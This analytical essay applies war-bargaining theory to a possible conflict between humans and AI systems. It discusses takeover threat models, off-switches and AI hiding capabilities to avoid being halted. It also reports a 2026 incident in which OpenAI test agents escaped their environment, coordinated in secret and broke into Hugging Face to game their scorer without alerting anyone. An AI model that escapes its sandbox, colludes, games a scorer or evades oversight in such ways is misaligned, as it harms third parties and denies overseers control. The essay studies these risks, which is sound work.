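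Fear could also start a war between evenly matched sides. Saklakov compares his game to a security dilemma, which has one equilibrium where neither side attacks and another where both do. Even an AI system that would rather obey may revolt if it expects humans to strike first, and humans may strike because they expect a revolt.

### Whether a stronger AI would rather trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that a powerful AI would usually gain more from compromise than from war, even if its goals differed from ours. Its skills would earn it high wages, which it could spend on whatever it wanted. A takeover attempt might fail or be discovered early, especially if it needed many allies, and the AI might not survive. War also destroys things both sides could have used. Barnett therefore thinks a rational and well-informed AI would tend to settle, though he doesn't claim this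 is certain.

He expects the law to protect people who can no longer compete. Retired people today live on property and pensions that younger, stronger people could take but mostly don't. AI systems might similarly respect human property, because each generation of systems would expect newer ones to overtake it and so would have an interest in a rule against robbing the weak.

Much of this argument relies on the AI side facing a substantial risk of failure. That risk is large at parity and small when the AI side is almost certain to win, so Barnett's case is strongest where power is fairly even. The argument about retirement could hold even under great inequality, but it requires many AI systems that can't be sure of staying dominant. A single system that was sure of this would have little such reason for restraint.

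Trade between unequal countries is also a poor guide to relations between humans and AI. A rich country gains more from trading with a poor neighbour than from conquering it, partly because much of the neighbour's wealth is its people's skills and willingness to work, which an invader can't easily seize. If AI systems did nearly all the work, human wealth would be mainly land, energy and other property, which a conqueror could take and use without the former owners' help.

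Economists usually answer the fear that AI will make human work worthless with comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited. Mohseni accepts this but finds it insufficient, because it implies only that humans add something to what the AI side produces, not that they add more than they need to live on. If humans need 0.2 of all resources and their cooperation adds only 0.05 to AI output, an AI side that doesn't care about them would still do better without them. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AI systems as a basis for trade, but these rights face the same limit once humans have little left to offer.

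Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. In a vastly richer economy, keeping people comfortable might take a tiny fraction of resources. Mohseni agrees that growth would reduce the share of resources needed to keep humans, and that humans would lose nothing if the AI side could get all it wanted without taking what they have. But if its goals are insatiable, meaning that it can always use more resources, even a tiny concession leaves it with less to put toward them. An AI side that neither needs nor fears humans would then make the concession only if it cared about them.

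How much it would have to care depends on how fast human needs shrink. Let the AI side give human welfare a weight between 0 and 1, with the rest of the weight on its own goal. For a fully independent AI side that humans can't hurt, Mohseni derives a minimum weight of

(capability × share humans need) ÷ (capability × share humans need + human welfare before AI)

In his units, human welfare before AI is about 0.63. If humans need a share of 0.2, the minimum weight is 0.24 at a capability of 1, 0.76 at 10 and 0.97 at 100. The exact numbers depend on the choice of units, but the minimum rises towards 1 in any units. But if the share humans need falls as fast as capability rises, the minimum stays the same, and an AI side that cares moderately about humans would be enough. Technology can reduce how much land, food and energy people need, but only up to a point. Housing everyone alive today at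 the population density of Bangladesh would take about 4 percent of the world's land, not counting the land needed to grow food.

Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would have insatiable goals. If they wouldn't, Barnett's position is much stronger, and Mohseni concedes that people who cared only about consumption would be easy to satisfy. But people may also want to be able to correct AI systems that go wrong. In Mohseni's model, even an AI side with limited goals will accept correction only if it cares enough about humans.

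The wastefulness of war, which Barnett points out, also protects humans less as the odds become more lopsided. Suppose the AI side needs nothing from humans, and a long war at even odds would destroy 0.3 of the resources. Humans could then expect to end up with 0.35 on average. If the AI side instead had a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.01, humans could expect about 0.10. The AI side would concede at most about 0.11 to avoid this second war, little more than half of the 0.2 that humans need in Mohseni's example.

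## The view that the speed of change matters more than the balance

The fear of parity and the fear of unequal power are both about how strong the two sides are at a given moment. In his 1996 article, Powell compared each side's strength with its current share of the territory, wealth or rights in dispute. He found that war is least likely when the division of these benefits matches the division of power, whether power is even or lopsided.

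In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory until one of them accepts an offer or attacks. Neither knows how willing the other is to fight. When one state becomes stronger, its rival is more likely to accept any particular demand, but the stronger state also demands more. Supporters of preponderance had emphasised the rival's readiness to give way, and supporters of balance had emphasised the growing demands. Powell built the model to see how the two effects combine.

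Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory by fighting a war. A side then gains from fighting only if its percentage chance of winning, minus 10, is more than the percentage of the territory it already holds. If one side holds 85 percent and has a 90 percent chance of winning, a war is worth 80 percent of the territory to it and nothing to its rival, so both prefer to keep what they have. If the odds are even instead, the rival could expect 40 percent from a war, which is more than the 15 percent it holds. Powell found that the probability of war is zero while the gap between power and benefits is small, and that it generally rises as the gap widens. Whether parity is safe therefore depends on whether the two sides also hold roughly equal shares.

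An AI side would probably start with almost no property or rights. Its power and its benefits would match as long as its chance of winning a war was also near zero. A gap would open if its power grew faster than people were willing to make concessions. Suppose its chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year and its share of the benefits by 0.02. With the same cost of war, it has something to gain from fighting after 15 months, when its chance of winning is only one in eight. If its chance rises by 0.03 a year instead, it reaches that point after ten years, when its chance is 0.3. In both cases the danger begins well before parity, but slower growth leaves far more time to respond.

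These growth rates are an addition to Powell's 1996 model, which held power fixed. Powell also found that if each side knew how willing the other was to fight, they would never go to war, however wide the gap.

### When a declining side attacks

Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even between two sides that know everything about each other. He thought that private information often explains long wars poorly, because a few battles should reveal much of what the two sides were hiding. But battles don't make a growing rival's promises easier to believe.

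In a preventive war, one side attacks while its odds are still good because it expects to become weaker. It would prefer a deal, but no promise its rival makes today can stop the rival from demanding better terms later.

To derive the condition for such a war, we compare what the declining side gets from fighting with the best peace its rival can offer. Suppose the disputed good yields 1 unit of benefit a year. The declining side would win a war fought now with probability p₁, and one fought next year or later with a lower probability p₂. War permanently destroys a share d of the good, and each side values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit today.

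If the declining side fights now, it can expect p₁(1 − d) a year from then on. An endless yearly income is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ) times the yearly amount, so war is worth

p₁(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ)

To avoid the war, the most the rising side can do is hand over the whole good this year, which is worth 1. From next year it will be strong enough to leave the declining side only what a war would bring at the new odds. The best possible peace is therefore worth

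1 + δp₂(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ)

The declining side attacks if war is worth more than this peace:

p₁(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ) > 1 + δp₂(1 − d) ÷ (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.2, war at even odds is worth 4 and peace is worth 1 + 7.2p₂. A side at parity therefore attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.42 by next year.

| Chance of winning now | Attacks if next year's chance is below | Smallest fall that leads to war |
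|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The stronger the declining side is, the smaller the loss of power that would lead it to attack. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.72 a year from war, so even if its rival concedes everything this year, it gains only 0.28 more than it would from war to make up for getting less in later years. At even odds, the same concession gains it 0.60. Humans could therefore be tempted to attack AI systems while still very likely to win, long before the two sides reached parity.

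On this view, the yearly change in the odds matters most, because a rising side can make up for a slow change with concessions as it happens. At even odds and with no change coming, humans would need 0.40 of the good to stay at peace. If their chance of winning is about to fall by 0.02, they need about 0.54 this year. If it is about to fall by 0.1, they need 1.12, which is more than the whole good. If their chance falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over twenty years, humans never gain from attacking, but if the same fall takes less than ten years, they gain from attacking at the start.

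The balance of power still has some influence. A side with less than a 12.5 percent chance of winning never attacks in this model, however fast it is declining. The balance may also affect how destructive a war would be, and a less destructive war is more tempting. If humans had a 90 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.01 of the good, an expected fall of little more than 0.01 would be enough to make them attack. If an even war would destroy 0.3, humans at parity would accept a fall of 0.10 without attacking.

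Leaders who care less about the future are less likely to start a preventive war. If leaders value next year half as much as this year, a side at 0.9 attacks only when it expects to fall below 0.55, and a side at parity never attacks.

Slow change makes war less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome good for humans. If their chance of winning fell by 0.02 a year until it reached 0.1, they would never gain from attacking and could end up with as little as 0.08 of the good.

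The rising side should usually wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this, because peace lets a rising state grow stronger. However, they also note that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Goldstein suggests that a rising side might strike first because it expects a preventive attack.

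A similar choice can arise when neither side's long-term strength is changing. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell showed that an advantage in striking first has the same effect as a large, rapid power shift, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. If a surprise cyberattack could decide a war, two sides that remain evenly matched might have hours to make the decision that a declining state has years to make.

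Leaders don't always attack when they fear a rival's rise. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but it never did. The condition shows when an attack would benefit the attacker, assuming that the forecast is right and that the war settles the matter for good, but leaders may doubt both assumptions.

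### Sudden gains, self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein expects the power shift between humans and AI to be large and fast. AI systems have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and companies have financial reasons to keep adding both. Models have also gained some abilities suddenly once they reached a certain scale. AI systems increasingly help develop other AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

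Predictable improvement is the least worrying of these. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that when power shifts continuously, rational rivals may still be able to prevent war by bargaining. He worries more about jumps in power, which have a long record of raising the risk of war. His examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the Czech sale of arms to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump.

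However, a jump in an AI's test score doesn't necessarily raise its chance of winning a war. A model might suddenly become good at arithmetic without becoming any harder to switch off. Self-improvement is a stronger reason for concern, because it could raise many military abilities at once and nobody knows where it would stop. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow and is unlikely to overtake the leader. Levy also pointed out that a fast shift gives the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

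Some agreements would themselves shift power. Goldstein's historical example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its holder a decisive military advantage. An off-switch would have a similar effect between humans and AI. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and that accepting an off-switch would cut the AI side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. The AI side would be the declining side. Since 0.1 is far below 0.42, it would rather fight than accept, even if humans gave it everything else in dispute for a year.

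Two sides can bargain over a limited power shift, so Goldstein is too pessimistic about disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise there either, because allowing limited self-improvement means allowing a limited power shift. Humans with an even chance of winning a conflict could accept a year of self-improvement that lowered their chance to 0.45 if they received 0.76 of the disputed good that year, but they could not accept one that lowered it to 0.40. Humans might similarly obtain off-switches for a few systems at a time.

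Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement. The preventive-war condition supports a limit on speed, but the limit has to be enforceable. If humans couldn't tell whether an AI side was improving faster than agreed, they would have the same reason to attack as before.

### Halting AI when both sides would lose by it

Mohseni applies this reasoning to AI that humans can still stop. In his two-period model, humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period. Halting it preserves the current agreement. If they let it continue, the two sides make a new agreement that reflects the AI side's greater power.

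Suppose humans and AI together produce 100 units a year, of which humans get 40. More advanced AI would raise the total to 1,000, but it would also let the AI side limit humans to 10. Humans therefore halt the transition, keeping their 40 and leaving the AI side with 60. Both sides would have preferred a future in which humans got 100 and the AI side 900, but once the AI side could keep 990, humans would have no way to make it give them 100.

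Mohseni shows that if the AI side could commit itself in advance, humans would halt it only when no available agreement was better for both. The AI side doesn't need to commit if it cares enough about humans to give them a good share anyway. If neither condition holds, humans have more reason to halt the AI side the more independence and bargaining power it would later have.

A mechanism for enforcing the promise would have to keep working against a party that might eventually outthink the people who designed it. Its terms would also depend on who had more power when the two sides agreed to it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such mechanisms while humans can still halt the transition. He also shows that if humans halt every AI system they know to be highly capable, such systems have a reason to hide their abilities, whatever their goals. A gradual rise in AI's power could then look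 sudden to humans when they discovered it.

The model assumes that humans can stop AI by deciding to. That is plausible when humans would almost certainly win a conflict, but when the two sides are evenly matched, trying to halt the AI side could start a war. The model also treats humans as one party when deciding whether to halt, but if one government stopped its own AI projects, another might continue with its own.

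### The same problem between states

A state that expects a rival to build much more powerful AI also has a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete, and any government considering one should expect this. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

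A state might start by spying on a rival's AI project, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training. If that wasn't enough, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Data centres above ground can't currently be protected from hypersonic missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build, leaving rivals plenty of time to sabotage the construction.

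"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, but that governments have to maintain it. The paper recommends that governments make clear how sabotage could escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals check that ordinary AI services aren't hiding a more dangerous project. The expected result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which would also delay the rise of any AI side that might challenge humans.

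MAIM relies on states being able to take preventive action with little harm to themselves. Under the preventive-war condition, such attacks are tempting even when the expected loss of power is small. If covert sabotage does the attacker little harm, states may use it often and against projects that pose no great threat. Whether this is more stable than an open race depends on whether the victims respond with more violence.

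Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that the fear of catastrophe would slow the race. In his model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize worth V if the AI proves safe, which happens with probability π. If it proves unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets none of the prize, so the two can expect

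leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between the two roles. A state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, however large D is.

Let I be 10, π be 0.5 and D be 200. Each state then wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 220. If the prize is worth 100, the leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so both race to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region". Doubling D, the loss from a catastrophe, raises the region's upper limit to 420 but still doesn't deter either state. In nuclear deterrence, a state can avoid the catastrophe by not attacking, so a worse war is a stronger reason for restraint.

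Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both could wait, each would get zero, which is better than losing 60. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the decision before a race has started and find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The follower in Tan's model also lacks the ability to sabotage the leader, which MAIM depends on.

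One of his remedies is to share the prize. In the example, closing the suicide region would require guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the prize. But the winner would have to honour this guarantee after gaining overwhelming power, so prize-sharing has a commitment problem of its own.

Another response is to question how much a state would gain by winning the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and find it especially plausible when states can't or won't commit to not using the technology to dominate others. But they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, states would have less reason to race or to attack whoever was ahead. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

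Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Ordinary reassurances are weak because the shift in power would be so large. A president who broke a public promise might damage the country's reputation, but reputation would matter less to a state that no longer depended on others. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work either, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and would be willing to spend just as much. Adversaries also know that a country's intentions can change when its leaders do, or when overwhelming power makes aggression more attractive.

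Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, although these would have to be worth more than it could gain by dominating others. More speculatively, the United States could build AI systems that refused to help threaten another country's survival. But developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and adversaries would struggle to confirm that there were no secret systems. The guarantee would also have to hold for every later system that AI helped design.

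They are more hopeful about adversaries who are unsure what the United States could do or would want to do. The preventive-war condition supports this view. Suppose an adversary now has a 50 percent chance of winning, which would fall to 10 percent if the United States gained and used overwhelming AI but would otherwise stay the same. The adversary gains from attacking only if it thinks the probability of that fall is above about 21 percent. American restraint could prevent the war by bringing the adversary's estimate below this level, even if some doubt remained.

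An AI side would have similar difficulty reassuring humans. Even if its current systems would keep an agreement, their successors might have different goals. But people can examine and retrain an AI system, which no government can do to another country's leaders. That would help only if the examination was reliable and the AI side allowed it.

### How long parity would last

The speed of change also affects whether humans and AI could fight a long war as equals. Assuming as before that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and counting chances between 0.4 and 0.6 as roughly even, parity would last for as long as the AI side takes to grow 2.25 times stronger relative to humans. That is a little under 1.2 doublings.

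| Time for the AI side's relative strength to double | Time from a 0.4 to a 0.6 chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 4 months | about 5 months |
| 1 year | about 14 months |
| 5 years | about 6 years |

The First World War lasted more than four years. In a war that long, the two sides would stop being evenly matched before the end unless the AI side's relative strength took more than three and a half years to double. Nobody knows how fast that strength would grow, and tests of AI capabilities don't measure it directly.

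The table also assumes that the war wouldn't affect growth, which is unlikely. An AI side would need electricity, repairs and new chips, and once the fighting began it would lose whatever humans had been supplying. Large data centres are hard to hide and, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, hard to defend. They also describe Taiwan as central to the production of AI chips, so damage there could slow the AI side in replacing lost chips.

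If the AI side grows quickly, destroying many of its chips once would gain humans little time. Suppose its strength is proportional to the number of chips it has, and that this number doubles every four months. Destroying half the chips would set it back four months, and destroying 90 percent would set it back about thirteen. To gain more time, humans would have to prevent it from replacing its losses. An AI side with its own mines, chip factories and power stations would recover, while one that relied on human workers might not. Even without new chips, the AI side might become stronger by improving its software, though it is unclear by how much.

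Humans would suffer from the same destruction. Their hospitals, banks and arms factories use many of the same power stations and data centres as the AI side, and they also need food. Parity would last longer if the war slowed both sides equally, but could end sooner if humans lost strength faster than the AI side.

Destroying the chip supply could make a long war between equals possible, but it could also weaken the reason for fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev criticised the existing theory of commitment problems for failing to explain how fighting could resolve such problems without destroying one side. If the AI side survived but could no longer grow, humans would have less reason to fear that it would soon overturn an agreement, which would remove one of the main obstacles to ending the war.

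If the AI side's power were growing quickly and both sides knew it, neither would have much reason to start a war at parity. The AI side could get much better odds by waiting a few months, and humans would have had better odds by attacking earlier. A war is more likely to start at parity if humans discover the AI side's strength late, or take too long to agree on how to respond.

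## Whether AI systems could act as one side, and whether its strength could be judged

The arguments so far rely on a single probability that "the AI side" would win. This assumes that AI systems would fight together and that somebody could estimate how strong they were.

### Routes to an AI side

Goldstein considers the objection that AI systems couldn't fight a war because they have no government. Goldstein replies that they might form a government, but that they would only need to make collective decisions well enough to gather power on the scale of a state's.

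He sketches how this could happen in stages. AI systems might begin by striking against the companies that use their labor, then pool resources for research to make them all more capable. They could make decisions by online poll, keep shared funds in cryptocurrency and use cyberattacks to punish systems that broke the rules. Later they might pay for a police force to protect them from hostile humans and rogue AI systems. Once that force could resist a small state, the AI systems could levy taxes. A very large AI corporation that protected AI systems' interests might also come to rival a state.

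War could also begin inside an existing country. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein thinks one between humans and AI would most likely start because states keep AI systems in a kind of slavery. Poorly coordinated systems might still be able to wage a guerrilla campaign, especially where political institutions were weak. If they won, they could found an AI state that later fought other states.

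Goldstein argues that how the AI systems are organised matters less than the strategic situation they are in. That may be right about whether a war breaks out, but it is less convincing about a war between evenly matched sides. AI systems fighting as guerrillas could do damage for years without coming close to an even chance of defeating humanity. To have that chance, they would probably have to combine much of their strength.

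AI systems might not act as one side, because two misaligned systems needn't have the same goals. Mohseni treats all AI systems as one party in most of his results, but he also considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources spread at the expense of the rest. Such variants would compete with each other, as well as with humans, for chips and electricity.

AI systems run on hardware that belongs to rival companies and governments. An owner can switch off its own systems, and a system might gain more by exposing a competitor's plot than by joining it.

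Humans would also have AI systems fighting for them. Suppose AI systems account for half of everyone's combined strength and, as in earlier examples, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If all the AI systems fight together, the odds are even. If a fifth of their strength fights for humans instead, the AI side's chance falls to 40 percent, and if half does, it falls to 25 percent. People could change sides too. If a fifth of human strength joined the AI side while a fifth of AI strength left it, the odds would be even again. The two sides could therefore become evenly matched, or stop being so, without any AI system becoming more capable.

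### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated in an attack that no human had ordered. An agent is an AI system that carries out long computer tasks by itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

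*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

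The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The agents also developed rules for owning a task, pausing work and vetoing a plan. Some signed their messages cryptographically so that others couldn't impersonate them.

These arrangements sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Another found that someone had changed shared files after it asked everyone to leave them alone.

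Collective action among people often fails because each person would rather leave the work to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding among AI agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help only the others, and one with a lot of working time left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to.

Their aim was much narrower than anything in Goldstein's scenarios. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They sought clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 21 showed an interest in helping their peers or the group. (An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it closely.) The agents could have passed without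 attacking anyone, because the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task. The investigators describe one that refused to take part in the attack, and found between three and six that considered alerting a human, though none did.

### How long humans took to respond

OpenAI's report shows that the attack in July followed two months of earlier signs.

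| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages, and an OpenAI team notices some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system, and takes it offline |
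| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the main model's family |
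| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. The company noticed the activity that led it to the attack eight days after the break-in began, and made the connection a day later. After that, it blocked the test within a day and shut down most of the models involved within three days.

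Hugging Face, the victim, reacted faster than the agents' owner and cut the agents off about two days after the break-in began. AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face used another AI to defend itself, so AI systems were working on both sides of even this small conflict.

### What the attack reveals about an AI side

The attack is good evidence that many copies of a model can organise themselves when they face the same problem, but much weaker evidence that AI systems in general would do so. About 95 percent of the agents ran one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the cooperation wasn't entirely spontaneous. Every agent would also have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. The attack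 didn't show whether the agents would have cooperated with a rival company's systems, or with each other if one agent's gain had been another's loss.

However, agents can benefit from each other's work without any agreement or shared goals. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found access credentials left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of an internal system.

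The attack was a computer break-in that lasted about two days and involved no sustained violence, so it was very far from an evenly matched war. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents gained extensive access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test. The agents also depended entirely on their opponent's side, since they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The attack faded on 12 July largely because many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

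Cotra, one of the investigators, was still alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump in cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The agents might come to control the company as it handed over more of its work, and by then governments and armies could depend on its products.

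Each step after the hidden presence is speculative. One commenter on her post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and concealing things helped them do it. The investigators' findings about motives fit this explanation well. But it is only partly reassuring, because the same methods could help agents pursue a much larger goal.

Cotra's scenario also has no period of open war between equals. The AI side would be hidden while it was weak, and humans would discover it, if at all, only once it was strong. If AI systems are most likely to form a side this way, the dangers of parity matter less than the danger that humans will be outmatched without knowing it.

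Further evidence could come from a fuller inquiry into the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such inquiries should cover, including whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The August investigation covered neither. Researchers would also need to put systems from rival companies together in a sealed environment, give them conflicting goals and see whether they still cooperated against the people in charge. If they cooperated even when it meant failing at their own tasks, and continued while operators tried to shut them down, it would be much easier to accept the assumption that AI systems would act as one side. If most of them competed or reported each other, humans would be more likely to face several separate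 conflicts.

### What the tests measure

If AI systems did form a side, both sides would need a reasonable idea of its strength, because if they disagree about the odds of winning, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take to do the same tasks. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

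METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold each year. Progress may have sped up since. A METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic, discussed by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems' contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress.

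A set of tasks stops being useful for measuring models once they can do nearly all of it. In May 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR had then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

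METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at judgement tasks than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

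Even below the 16-hour limit, the estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January and re-estimated the same models, its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and its figures for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

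An error of that size would matter a great deal if the two sides were nearly even. Suppose an AI side's strength were proportional to its horizon and the true odds were even. Overestimating the horizon by a factor of 2.3 would raise the AI side's estimated chance of winning to 70 percent, and underestimating it by the same factor would lower that estimate to 30 percent.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't necessarily mean steady gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

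Critics also doubt that the horizons carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems succeed only at much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. He says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. He attributes the gap to tests that favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. Few tasks in war are like that, so the tests could make an AI side look stronger than it was.

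### Why scores are not odds

Better tests of this kind still wouldn't give the odds of winning a war, because a time horizon describes only the AI system and the odds also depend on its opponent. In July the agents faced a company that had overlooked several alarms and turned off some of the safeguards it uses on its public products. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. With the same test scores, the agents would probably have achieved much less against a better-prepared defender.

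Scores also leave out physical dependence. METR's tasks don't measure how long a system could keep running without human help.

Tests of single agents may also understate what AI systems can do, since Wijk and colleagues judged that the July group reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone. Even without teamwork, more agents have a better chance of success. If one agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way into a system, 700 independent attempts have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but nobody can work it out from a single copy's score.

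Large numbers of agents don't guarantee success either. The agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but didn't find one during the period the investigators studied. An estimate of their strength based on their successful break-in would be higher than one based on whether they achieved their goal.

Realistic contests would be more informative than test scores. Large groups of agents could attack sealed copies of real networks while human teams, with AI systems of their own, defended them. Companies could also hold drills to measure how long their staff took to discover and shut down agents that were trying to keep running. If forecasters usually predicted the results correctly from test scores, the scores would be a fair guide to that type of fight, but they would still reveal little about a war over food, fuel and chip factories. The results would also go out of date quickly, because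 at METR's estimated growth rate, a contest held a year ago would have tested systems with about a seventh of today's time horizon.

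## Whether evenly matched wars are more frequent, longer and costlier

Nobody can yet work out an AI side's chance of winning a war, but political scientists have been estimating the relative strength of states for decades. Their data go back to 1816, so they can be used to check whether evenly matched states fight more often and for longer than unevenly matched ones. The results depend heavily on how researchers define strength.

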